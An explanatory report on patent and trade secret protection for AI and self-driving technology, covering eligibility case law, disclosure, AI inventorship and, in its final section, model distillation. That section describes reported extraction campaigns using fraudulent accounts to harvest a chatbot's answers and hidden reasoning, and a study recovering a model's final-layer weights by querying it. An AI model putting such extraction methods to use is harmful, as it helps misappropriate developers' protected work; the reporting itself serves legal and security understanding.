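# Patents and Trade Secrets for AI and Self-Driving Technology, and the Enforcement of Patents Abroad

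## What do patents and trade secrets protect?

Patents and trade secrets are the two main legal tools a company can use to stop others from using its technical knowledge. A patent gives its owner the right to exclude everyone else from using an invention for a limited time. The government grants this right in exchange for the applicant publicly explaining how the invention works. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner does not have to register or publish the information, but can sue only those who obtained, disclosed or used it wrongfully.

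The maker of a self-driving car may have designed new optics for the lidar, the sensor that measures distance with laser light. Its programmers have written sensor-fusion code, which combines the readings of lidar, cameras and radar into a single picture of the road. The company also has recordings of real driving, methods for training a machine-learning model on those recordings, and simulation tools for testing the software in situations too rare or too dangerous to stage. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. A rival can buy the car and take the lidar apart, but it will not find the training method there, because that stays on the maker's own computers. The weights are less exposed than the lidar but more exposed than the training method, since each car may carry a copy.

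Companies have tended to patent some of their technology and keep some of it secret. According to the Michigan Technology Law Review post *Intellectual Property Considerations for Protecting Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, the parts supplier Bosch holds numerous patents in areas such as lidar, satellite navigation and infrared imaging, while many companies keep software and machine-learning data secret. The post treats patents and trade secrets as mutually exclusive, which is correct for any single piece of information, but a car embodies many pieces, and its maker can choose separately for each.

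### How a patent works

Suppose the maker wants a US patent on the lidar optics. Its application must describe the invention and end with one or more patent claims, which are numbered sentences that define what others may not make, use or sell. The wording of the claims determines what the patent covers, regardless of the design of the product on sale. If a claim specifies a rotating mirror with a detector behind it, a rival's lidar with no moving mirror will normally fall outside that claim, even if the rival's engineers learned much from reading the patent.

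An examiner then compares the claims with what people already knew. The invention must be new. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) explains in its general guide that an invention is not new if it was patented, published, sold, used publicly or otherwise made available to the public before the filing date, for example in a trade-show demonstration or a YouTube video. Inventors can still file within a year of their own disclosures. The invention must also be non-obvious, meaning that a person with ordinary skill in the field would not have found the step from earlier work obvious. A change of size or colour ordinarily fails this test. According to JIPEL, an intellectual property journal at New York University, the Supreme Court broadened the obviousness inquiry in *KSR v. Teleflex*, which left patents more open to attack. There is also the threshold question of patent eligibility, which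 is whether a patent can cover this kind of thing at all. Eligibility is rarely a problem for a lens design but is a serious obstacle for machine-learning software.

Under U.S. Code's *35 U.S.C §112. Specification* (2011), a patent's description must enable any person skilled in the field to make and use the invention. The USPTO's examiners' manual still uses the test from a 1916 Supreme Court case, which is whether a reader would need undue or unreasonable experimentation to make the invention work. So if the optics work only after an alignment procedure that a competent engineer could not reasonably find alone, the maker must disclose that procedure. The maker has more freedom to withhold refinements, because although an applicant is supposed to describe the best way it knows to carry out the invention, since 2011 courts may not invalidate a patent for failure to do so.

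The patent office publishes most applications 18 months after the earliest filing date, when it may not yet have decided whether to grant the patent. The average wait for a patent is 20 months from filing, according to JIPEL. If the examiner refuses the claims after publication, the applicant has no patent and can no longer protect the published information as a trade secret.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*, a patent lasts from the day the patent office issues it until 20 years after the filing date, as long as the owner keeps paying fees. Time spent in examination therefore shortens the protection. To compensate, the law extends the term by a day for each day the office takes beyond 14 months to give its first response, or beyond three years to issue the patent, with some exceptions.

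A patent gives its owner the right to exclude others from making, using, selling or importing the invention. It does not give the owner a right to build the invention, since the maker's improved lidar may still fall under someone else's older and broader patent. Under the basic definition of infringement in the U.S. Code, anyone who makes, uses or sells the invention without permission infringes, even if they have never heard of the patent. An engineer who independently arrives at the same optics in good faith therefore infringes just as a copyist does. A company has a narrow defence if it was already using a process commercially in the United States, even internally, at least a year before the patent owner filed or publicly disclosed the invention. The company must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and it cannot license the defence to anyone else. The defence gives some protection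 to a firm that keeps its training methods secret if a rival later patents them.

The patent office does not police infringement, so the owner has to sue. Courts presume that a patent is valid, and a defendant who disputes this must prove otherwise. An owner who wins receives damages of at least a reasonable royalty, roughly what a licence would have cost, and the court can increase the damages up to three times. An injunction, an order to stop infringing, is less certain because the U.S. Code lets courts grant one according to "the principles of equity", which means a judge weighs the fairness of the order in each case.

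### How a trade secret works

The driving data and the training method are better suited to secrecy. The main U.S. federal statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which gave owners their first civil claim for misappropriation in federal court, according to IPWatchdog's *Back When the Supreme Court Got It Right On IP* (2024). State trade secret laws still apply alongside it. The definition in U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) is easily broad enough to cover model weights and driving logs, since it includes all types of business, scientific and technical information, such as programs, methods and compilations, however they are stored.

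Information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Until 2016, the test referred to "the public" instead of people who could profit from the information. Because Congress narrowed the test, a calibration technique that every lidar engineer knows does not qualify merely because the public doesn't know it.

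The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive (2016), which member states had to write into their national law by June 2018, requires much the same elements: secrecy, commercial value that comes from the secrecy, and reasonable steps to preserve it. Secrecy depends on what is generally known among people who normally deal with that kind of information. A combination can be secret even when its components are not, which helps a company whose training method consists of published techniques in an unpublished order and proportion.

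The measures that protect a trade secret need only be reasonable. According to JIPEL, American courts expect precautions that are worth their cost, not an "impenetrable fortress". For model weights, these would likely include encryption, a short list of people with access, and confidentiality agreements for everyone on that list.

Misappropriation means acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret by improper means or in breach of a duty. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and persuading someone to break a promise of secrecy. If an engineer takes the weights to a new employer, that employer is liable for using them if it knew, or had reason to know, where they came from. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))* treats memorised facts as potential trade secrets, so in principle it makes no difference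 whether the engineer copied a file or learned the facts by heart. The EU directive, however, gives employers no ground for limiting workers' use of the experience and skills they honestly acquired on the job.

A trade secret gives no protection against someone who gets the information honestly. The US definition of improper means expressly excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering, which is studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. The EU directive likewise allows independent discovery and the observation, disassembly or testing of a product on the market. If a competitor's researchers independently develop the same training method, they may use it, publish it or, if it meets the conditions, apply for a patent on it.

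Trade secret protection has no fixed term. It can last for decades or end within hours, and because no court can restore a secret once it is public, the remedies lean towards speed. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a judge can forbid actual or threatened misappropriation and, in extraordinary circumstances, order officers to seize property before the court hears the other side. An injunction may not stop a person from taking a job, and any conditions it places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows. The owner can recover its actual loss plus any further profit the wrongdoer made, or else a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court may award up to twice that amount in addition. The owner must sue within three years of when it discovered the misappropriation or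 should have discovered it.

In Europe, courts can issue injunctions and order the recall or destruction of goods that benefit significantly from the stolen secret. Damages are meant to compensate, and the directive does not require member states to introduce punitive damages. A company that obtained the secret in good faith may be able to pay compensation instead of having to stop using it.

| | Patent (US) | Trade secret (US, with EU differences) |
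|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | New, useful and non-obvious processes, machines, manufactured articles and materials | Almost any valuable technical or business information, including data and weights |
| Cost | Drafting, filing and examination, then maintenance fees | No filing fee, but a continuing cost of security |
| Time to obtain | About 20 months on average from filing | None |
| Duration | Until 20 years after filing, with some adjustments | As long as the secret survives |
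| What defeats it | Earlier publication, use or sale; obviousness; poor disclosure; ineligible subject matter | Publication; careless security; independent discovery; reverse engineering |
| Remedies | At least a reasonable royalty, up to triple damages; injunction at the court's discretion | Loss plus unjust profit, or a royalty; up to twice as much again for malice (not required in the EU); injunction; seizure |

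A company cannot sell products made by a secret process for years and then patent the process. In *Celanese v. International Trade Commission* (2024), a chemical company had sold a product made by its secret process for more than a year before filing for patents on the process. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, held that those sales barred the patents. A carmaker that sells cars running a model trained by a secret method probably has one year from the first sale to file for a patent on the method.

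### Why US law allows both

American courts disagreed about whether a state could protect something as a trade secret if its owner could have patented it, until the Supreme Court settled the question in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* in 1974. Harshaw, a division of Kewanee, had spent over $1 million between 1949 and 1966 developing a way to grow a 17-inch crystal for detecting radiation. Former employees who had signed confidentiality agreements formed or joined Bicron, which grew a crystal of that size within about eight months of being founded. A trial court applied Ohio law and barred them from using 20 of the 40 secrets Harshaw claimed, but the appeals court reversed. Harshaw had used its processes commercially for more than a year, so it could no longer patent them, and the appeals court held that Ohio could not grant it a monopoly instead.

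The Supreme Court sided with Harshaw. Chief Justice Burger asked what would happen to disclosure if trade secret law disappeared. Owners of unpatentable know-how would have nothing worth filing. Some owners of inventions of doubtful patentability would file, and some would obtain invalid patents that rivals would pay to license rather than challenge in court. Clearly patentable inventions were the hard case. Burger accepted that a state law could not stand if it created a substantial risk that owners of such inventions would not seek patents. He saw no such risk, because trade secret law gives much weaker protection than a patent. He called patent law a "barrier" and trade secret law a "sieve". He added that several people tend to make the same discovery at around the same time, so an invention kept secret would soon become known anyway.

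The patent office now publishes most applications at 18 months, which weakens Burger's argument that doomed applications would teach the public nothing because the office kept them confidential. His confidence that inventors would choose patents also looks doubtful. Justice Marshall, who agreed only with the result, already thought that the option of secrecy deterred some inventors from seeking patents, especially those who meant to use the invention themselves. *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property* (Hall, Helmers and colleagues, 2012) reports a 2008 US survey in which 67% of firms that did research rated trade secrets important and 41% said the same of ordinary patents, though some of those secrets were surely unpatentable.

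Justice Douglas, dissenting, would have allowed damages for broken promises but no injunction because, he reasoned, an injunction gave Harshaw perpetual protection without requiring it to disclose anything. The protection was not necessarily perpetual, since the trial court's order would lapse for any secret that became public. The Court had left the final decision to Congress, whose 2016 statute strengthened trade secret protection without excluding patentable inventions.

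### Borders, copyright and contract

Territoriality is the principle that a patent has effect only in the country or region that granted it. If a company patents its optics only in the United States, a German factory can build them and sell them in Japan without infringing the American patent, but the factory infringes if it ships them to California. To stop the factory from making them, the company needs a patent with effect in Germany. As a small exception, a foreign car that enters the United States temporarily may use a patented invention for its own needs if its home country gives American vehicles the same privilege. US trade secret law is less strictly tied to the border. It applies to conduct abroad if the wrongdoer is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if someone committed an act inside the country that furthered the wrong.

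Copyright and contracts cover some of what patents and trade secrets do not. Copyright protects the form of expression. In the USPTO's example, the author of a description of a machine can stop others from copying the description but not from building the machine. Similarly, a rival infringes by copying the sensor-fusion source code but not by writing its own program for the same calculation. Copyright is harder to apply to model weights, because a training run produces them, not a programmer. A contract binds only the people who agree to it, but it can create the duty of confidence on which a trade secret claim rests. Hall and colleagues cite American evidence that owners of secrets are more likely to win against employees and business partners who have signed a confidentiality agreement. In the EU, a contract can also restrict reverse engineering, because the directive protects people who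 take a product apart only if no legally valid duty limits what they may learn. It is less clear how far terms of use can prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs so that it acquires similar abilities.

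## Can machine-learning and self-driving inventions be patented?

Companies can patent machine-learning and self-driving inventions in all major patent systems, but a claim that merely applies an existing model to a new task rarely succeeds. In the United States, such a claim usually fails the test for patent eligibility, which comes before the question of whether the invention is new. The European Patent Office (EPO) finds almost every computer-based claim eligible, but ignores the non-technical parts when deciding whether the invention was obvious.

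### The Alice test

The Supreme Court has read three exceptions to patent eligibility into the US statute: laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. The exception for abstract ideas affects machine learning because a model is a long series of calculations and courts treat mathematics as abstract.

The current test comes from *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014). Alice had patented a scheme in which a computer acts as a go-between in financial trades so that neither side pays without being paid. At step one, a court asks whether the claim as a whole is about an abstract idea, not just whether it involves one. If the claim is about an abstract idea, then at step two the court looks for an "inventive concept", something in the rest of the claim that makes it significantly more than the idea itself. Alice's claims failed because using a go-between was an old commercial practice and the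 computer was an ordinary one.

For software, judges usually ask whether the claim improves how a computer works or just uses a computer as a tool. In *Enfish v. Microsoft* (2016), the Federal Circuit upheld claims to a new structure for database tables. In *McRO v. Bandai Namco* (2016), it upheld a method of animating a character's lips using fixed rules about the order and timing of speech sounds, where animators had previously used their own judgment. Borella complains on the blog Patent Docs that the test is so subjective that almost any claim can pass or fail.

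### Recentive v. Fox

The Federal Circuit first ruled on the patent eligibility of applied machine learning in April 2025, in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox Corp.* Recentive had sued Fox over four patents. Some claimed a way of scheduling live events. The software trains a model on past events to learn how factors such as venues, ticket prices and performers' fees relate to attendance or profit. A user then enters the details of a future series and says which goals matter most. The model produces a schedule and revises it when the details change. The other patents covered "network maps", which assign live events to television stations in different cities. The software uses machine learning to choose the map with the best overall ratings, and updates it in real time.

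A Delaware trial court dismissed the suit in September 2023 without taking evidence, according to the case history in Recentive Analytics' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025). The Federal Circuit agreed. Recentive had conceded that repeated training was a known technique and that its patents did not claim a specific way of improving the algorithm. The court considered such training and updating "incident to the very nature of machine learning". Neither the claims nor the descriptions explained how Recentive had achieved any improvement. It made no difference that the model worked faster than human schedulers, or that nobody had used one for this purpose before.

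Borella objects that the court ignored a possibly unconventional feature of Recentive's claims, which called for updates in real time, whereas companies usually run a trained model for some time before retraining it. Borella may be right about ordinary practice, but the scheduling claim does not specify how to do the updating, so it would have covered even a rival's completely different method.

According to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims*, the judges limited their holding to generic machine learning in new data environments, where the patent discloses no improvement to the models. Recentive argued in its Supreme Court petition that this amounted to a categorical ban on patenting applications of machine learning. It had already told the Federal Circuit that the judges were confusing eligibility with novelty and obviousness.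 On 8 December 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in force without endorsing it. *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis* (Brachmann, 2026) reports that the Court turned away two more eligibility petitions about computer-related inventions on 16 November 2026. In *Federal Circuit Opinion on Patent Eligibility of Machine Learning Applications*, Lerner, Ozdamar and colleagues (2025) expect *Recentive* to make secrecy more attractive to some firms.

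### Ex parte Desjardins

The US patent office has become more willing to grant patents on machine-learning inventions. Its leading decision concerns an application by the AI laboratory DeepMind that addressed a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a network that can read German road signs may lose much of that ability when engineers train it further on Japanese ones.

DeepMind's claim covers a way of preventing this. After the model is trained on the first task, the method estimates how important each parameter is to that task. It then trains the model on the second task with an objective that includes a penalty based on those estimates. In the best-known version, the penalty for each parameter is its importance multiplied by the square of the distance it has moved from its old value. Training can therefore change unimportant parameters freely while keeping important ones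 close to their old values.

The examiner had rejected the claims only for obviousness. In March 2025 the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the office's internal tribunal, upheld that rejection and on its own initiative added another for ineligibility. In July it refused to reconsider, citing *Recentive*, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Post-Grant Patent Updates* (2026). John Squires, the office's new director, then reviewed the case with two senior colleagues and withdrew the ineligibility rejection in *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025).

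Squires accepted that the claim recites mathematics, because the method computes an approximate probability distribution over the parameter values. But under the office's version of step one, a claim that recites an abstract idea still passes if it integrates the idea into a practical application, and Squires found that this one did. The method lets a model learn new tasks without losing old ones, and it saves storage because one model can do the work of several. He saw this as an improvement in how the model itself operates. The claim also included the step of protecting performance on the first task, and the description alone would not have been enough without it.

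Squires also argued on policy grounds that the board had in effect treated all machine learning as an unpatentable algorithm running on generic parts, and that such reasoning endangered American leadership in AI. He wanted examiners to limit patents mainly through the rules on novelty, obviousness and disclosure. DeepMind's claims illustrate how that could work. The company won on eligibility, but it still did not have a patent because Squires left the obviousness rejection in place.

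In November 2025 the USPTO made the decision precedential (*PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision*, 2025). A month later Charles Kim, a deputy commissioner, added it to the examiners' manual through a memorandum, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (2025). Examiners must first check whether the description has enough detail, beyond a bare assertion, for a skilled reader to recognise a technical improvement. They then check whether the claim includes the steps that produce the improvement, although it need not mention the improvement itself. Kim also warned examiners against dismissing parts of a claim as generic computer components without considering what those parts contribute.

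Kim presented the changes as consistent with existing practice, but the board soon applied *Desjardins* well beyond training methods. In *Ex parte Carmody*, decided on 30 December 2025, it reversed an eligibility rejection of an AI-based business method whose claims described a modular machine-learning system with defined training datasets. Fish & Richardson's *PTAB Reverses § 101 Rejection Under Desjardins Framework* treats this as further evidence that the office is widening eligibility, though the firm is not a neutral observer because it represented DeepMind in *Desjardins*. Applicants can also file expert declarations explaining why a skilled reader would see a technical advance. According to Glass and Keane (2026) in *Patent Eligibility Bulletin*, the office updated its advice on these declarations in April 2026 and reports that applicants who use them are having success.

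### Why a granted patent can still fall

Nobody appeals when an examiner grants a patent, so the courts may not consider its eligibility until years later, when the owner sues a rival and the rival argues that the patent is invalid. The courts then decide the legal question afresh, under their own precedents. *Thanks for Your Input* (Crouch, 2025) explains that judges do not defer to the patent office's guidance because the office has no authority to settle what the eligibility statute means.

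Crouch's example is *Rideshare Displays v. Lyft*, which the Federal Circuit decided three days after *Desjardins*. Rideshare had claimed a system that shows matching codes on a passenger's phone and a display in the car, so the passenger gets into the right car. The office's board had found some amended claims eligible as a technological solution to a technological problem. The court reversed, comparing the system to the hand-printed name cards that drivers hold up at airports. It also noted that the office's 2019 eligibility guidance did not bind it.

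The court's 2026 rulings have gone the same way. In *Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2026), the university had patented a method of using a database of past cases to answer questions asked in ordinary language. The method used case-based reasoning, an established AI technique that the university argued nobody had previously applied to language processing. Judge Dyk, who also wrote *Recentive*, replied that this was an argument about novelty, and that applying a known technique to a new field remained abstract even if the applicant was the first to do it.

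*Dental Monitoring SAS v. Align Technology, Inc* (2026), decided in July, is closer to the work of a self-driving company because it concerned image recognition. A patient photographs their teeth with a phone while wearing an aligner, and a neural network measures the gap between tooth and aligner. One claim required training on more than 1,000 labelled images. Judge Lourie held that choosing particular training data is a normal part of machine learning, not a technological improvement. The owner also argued that the network measured more precisely than an orthodontist could, but the claim did not require that precision. The text of the patents weakened the owner's case because it allowed users to pick the network from a list of well-known ones, including networks made by Google and Microsoft.

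These two rulings are nonprecedential, so later panels need not follow them. Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning* notes that the court did not declare computer vision or trained networks ineligible as a class, and recommends *McRO* as the model for claims that survive. But Dyk also relied on *GoTV v. Netflix*, a February 2026 decision that required claims to contain a specific implementation that improves how the computer functions. According to Coviello in *Federal Circuit Patent Watch*, the outcome of *Constellation Designs v. LG* that April also depended on whether the patent claimed a result or a concrete implementation.

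A patent that the office grants on the reasoning in *Carmody* therefore looks vulnerable, especially if it is distinguished mainly by its choice of training data. A patent on a method like DeepMind's has better prospects, because the *Recentive* court expressly left open the possibility of patenting improvements to the models. But a defendant could cite *SAP America v. InvestPic* (2018), where the Federal Circuit held new statistical techniques for analysing investments ineligible because the advance they made was mathematical.

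Congress could settle the matter by changing the statute. Osenga (2026) argues for legislation in *The Supreme Court Broke Patent Eligibility*. The Senate Judiciary Committee considered the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act in July 2026. Several senators strongly supported the bill, while others worried about its effect on healthcare costs, according to Law360's *Patent Eligibility Bill Divides Senators Over Health Costs*.

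### Europe and China

The European Patent Convention, which also covers the United Kingdom, excludes computer programs and mathematical methods from patentability, but only "as such". The European Patent Office interprets this exclusion narrowly, so a claim avoids it by involving any hardware, even an ordinary computer.

The next stage, deciding whether the invention was obvious, is the difficult one. Under an approach named after the 2002 decision *Comvik*, the EPO counts only features that contribute to the invention's technical character. The examiner starts from the closest earlier technology, works out what technical problem the invention solves, and then asks whether a skilled person would have found the solution obvious. A clever business idea earns no credit, because the examiner treats it as an instruction from a manager that the skilled person must carry out.

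In G 1/19 (2021), the EPO's highest tribunal applied this approach to simulations. The applicant had claimed software that models how pedestrians move through a building, so that designers can test a layout before construction. The tribunal held that a simulation must have a technical effect beyond the normal running of a program. Modelling physical things or helping engineers check a design is not enough by itself. The effect need not always be physical, and calculated results can count if the claim ties them to a technical use such as controlling a machine. The application later failed for lack of an inventive step. A company that simulates pedestrians to test its driving software faces the same problem, and would do better to claim a technical use of the results as well as the simulation itself.

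British courts took a different approach for almost 20 years. Under *Aerotel* (2006), they first asked whether an invention made a new technical contribution, ignoring anything the law excluded from patenting. The case that ended this practice concerned Emotional Perception AI's application to patent a neural network that recommends music and other files likely to produce a similar emotional response. The UK patent office refused the application in 2022, the High Court disagreed in 2023, and the Court of Appeal sided with the office in 2024 (Klos, 2026).

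In February 2026, in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the UK Supreme Court unanimously allowed the company's appeal. The court rejected the company's argument that a neural network is not a computer program. It defined a program as instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to manipulate data, and a network's weights and mathematical operations fit that definition whatever hardware runs them. But the patent exclusion for computer programs did not apply, because a network can operate only on some form of hardware, so the claims involved more than a program as such.

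The UK Supreme Court did not grant the company a patent but sent the application back to the patent office. The office must first set aside any features that do not contribute to the technical character of the whole invention, then assess novelty and inventive step. British examiners had never done this filtering before, and the court declined to define it further or to impose the EPO's method of assessing obviousness. The application may still fail if recommending songs by mood is found to be a non-technical aim.

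China's practice resembles Europe's. Its patent office asks whether the claim as a whole uses technical means to solve a technical problem, and it gives credit for an algorithm that works together with the technical features. It also accepts some algorithms that make a computer system run better. Guidelines in force since January 2026 add a limit that affects self-driving. In their example, a car that uses pedestrians' age and sex to decide whom to protect in an unavoidable crash is unpatentable because it offends social morality.

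### Three sample claims

Suppose a robotaxi company trains a standard neural network on past trips and uses it to assign cars to districts to maximize fare revenue. A US court would almost certainly hold a claim to this ineligible under *Recentive*, and an examiner should reject it too. At the EPO, the claim would pass the hardware test but fail for obviousness. The examiner would set aside the goal of earning more in fares because it is a business aim, leaving only a known network on an ordinary computer.

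The company also develops a better training method, which teaches its driving model to recognise Japanese road signs without losing its ability to recognise German ones. If the claim includes the steps that preserve the old skill, the US office should find it eligible under *Desjardins*, and the claim has a reasonable chance in court. The EPO might be stricter about a claim that covers any model for any purpose. In T 702/20 (2022), an EPO appeal board was not persuaded by a neural network with fewer connections, even though it needed less storage, because it had no specified technical purpose. Storage savings had helped DeepMind in the United States. The company should therefore limit at least some of its European claims to recognising road signs in camera images. In both places, the company may still have trouble detecting infringement, because rivals train their models in private.

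The braking system is the strongest candidate of the three, provided the company's claim specifies how it works. The claim might require the car to weight lidar and radar readings by each sensor's measured error in the current weather, calculate the time to a collision, and brake at a threshold that depends on the road's grip. In *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a process in which a computer repeatedly recalculates the curing time of rubber and opens the press at the right moment. Kim's memorandum also cites *Thales Visionix v. United States* (2017), where the Federal Circuit upheld a particular arrangement of motion sensors and a particular way of using their raw data to track an object on a moving platform. The subject matter should also qualify in Europe, because controlling a vehicle is plainly technical.

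A claim to "analysing sensor data with a neural network and braking when necessary" would be much weaker. It describes what human drivers already do, and a defendant would compare it to *Dental Monitoring*. Involving a physical vehicle would not necessarily make the claim eligible. In *American Axle v. Neapco* (2020), the Federal Circuit held a claim to a method of making car driveshafts ineligible because it essentially called for applying a law of physics without specifying how. In Europe, the claim would still count as technical, but an examiner could easily find it obvious.

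### Disclosing the training data

Even a well-drafted braking claim can fail if the application gives too little detail about how to train the model. The leading European decision is T 161/18 (2020). The applicant had used a neural network to convert blood pressure measured away from the heart into pressure in the aorta, from which a device could calculate how much blood the heart pumps. The application specified little about the training data except that it should come from patients of different ages, sexes, builds and states of health. An EPO appeal board held that a skilled reader could not reproduce the invention from this description. It also found no inventive step, because the applicant had not shown that a network trained according to such vague instructions would produce the promised effect.

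Under the EPO's guidelines, applicants need to disclose any characteristics of the data that the technical effect depends on, unless a skilled reader could work them out without undue effort. They generally do not have to disclose the dataset itself. For example, a carmaker might have to reveal that its braking model needs many examples of near-collisions on wet roads at night, and how its staff label them, but it could keep the recordings secret.

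US law has no separate disclosure rule for training data, only the general requirement that a patent describe the invention well enough for others to make and use it. The eligibility rules now also push applicants to disclose more. Recentive lost partly because its patents did not explain how they improved anything, and Kim told examiners to disregard improvements that an applicant only asserts. A company that keeps its training method secret by leaving it out of the application may therefore lose the patent for lack of enablement or for ineligibility.

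### Who counts as the inventor

The application must also name a human inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this rule by naming his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor of a food container and a flashing emergency light. The US patent office refused his applications. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit upheld the refusal because the statute defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court read to mean a human being. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal in 2023. The EPO and the UK Supreme Court also refused to accept DABUS as an inventor.

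The Federal Circuit did not decide whether inventions that people make with the help of AI can be patented. In February 2024 the patent office told examiners to ask whether at least one person had contributed significantly to each claim, borrowing the test that courts use for joint inventors. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025. The office now regards AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and uses the joint-inventor test only to decide which of several people qualify as inventors. A person working alone with AI must meet the traditional test of conception, which requires them to have formed in their own mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

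This is simpler to apply, but not necessarily more lenient. An engineer who works out how a braking controller should weigh its sensors, and uses a model to write and test the code, has clearly conceived the invention. If the engineer only asks a model for a better controller and accepts its design, it is doubtful whether any human conceived it. The office normally accepts the names on an application without investigating, so a rival defending an infringement suit may be the first to raise the problem. The court would then apply its own view of conception, and the owner's best evidence would be records of what the engineer knew and decided before the model produced its answer.

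## Can a competitor lawfully copy a secret model by studying what it does?

A competitor can lawfully study how a rival's AI model behaves, and it can usually train its own model on the rival model's answers without infringing a copyright or a patent. Whether this could violate trade secret law is unsettled in the United States. Much depends on how the competitor got access to the model, because trade secret law permits reverse engineering but not deception.

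### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many prompts and stores the answers. The developer then trains the student on these pairs, gradually adjusting its weights so that it gives a higher probability to each word of the teacher's answer. After enough examples, the student also responds to new prompts much as the teacher would. The developer never sees the teacher's weights or code, and the student has different weights, often far fewer of them.

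In the version of the technique that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, the student model learned from the teacher model's full list of probabilities. For example, given an image of a shape by the road, the teacher might assign 80% to a pedestrian, 19% to a cyclist and 1% to a post. The student learns more from these figures than from the single answer "pedestrian", because they also show that pedestrians look more like cyclists than like posts. Commercial chatbots generally return only text, without these probabilities. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that developers now also train on the text alone or have the teacher grade the student's attempts.

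Some projects use only a few thousand answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. Machine translation helped them turn these into 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. A driving model is harder to copy this way, because a rival riding in the car can record when it brakes but not what its sensors detected.

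### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the developers generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Its evidence included data attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It did not object to distillation in general, and noted that AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones.

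The US government has taken up the accusation but has not yet changed the law. In April a House committee approved the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A day later the White House issued a memorandum on the subject. In July its technology chief, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) notes that he did not explain how the government knew this.

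In a joint advisory in September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. The advisory appears to get at least one detail wrong. It includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use.

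In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee recommended penalizing "illicit extraction". That month, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the model theft bill. Another bill, introduced in October, would have the government's standards institute write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

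### Is there a secret in what customers can see?

An owner who sues a distiller for misappropriation must first identify a secret that the distiller took. The distiller obtains the model's answers, which the company gives to anyone with an account, but not its weights, which are clearly secret. In an essay published by the Institute for Law and AI, Sokhansanj therefore doubts that ordinary answers can qualify as trade secrets. A post on the law blog IPKat, *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, makes the same argument about the EU's Trade Secrets Directive.

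*When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, in the newsletter Legal Layer, replies that the answers only reveal the secret, which on this theory is the learned behaviour encoded in the model's weights. That behaviour is hard to define. The article accepts that no court would protect a general ability, such as being good at programming. The owner also cannot claim that its weights were copied, because the student model's weights are different. It would have to define the secret as something in between, and nobody has yet shown a court what that would be.

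In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) queried two small OpenAI models and recovered all the weights in each model's final layer for under $20. An owner would have a stronger argument that these weights were secret, although one layer is far from a working model.

Hidden reasoning may also qualify. Many models work through a problem in text that the company does not show in full to customers. Sokhansanj agrees that the case would be different if distillers obtained this text, but in July 2026 saw no evidence that they had. Anthropic had already reported that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic alleged in October that distillers were making large numbers of requests to extract that reasoning. A reconstruction may not match the original, so the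 owner would still need to show that the distiller obtained something secret.

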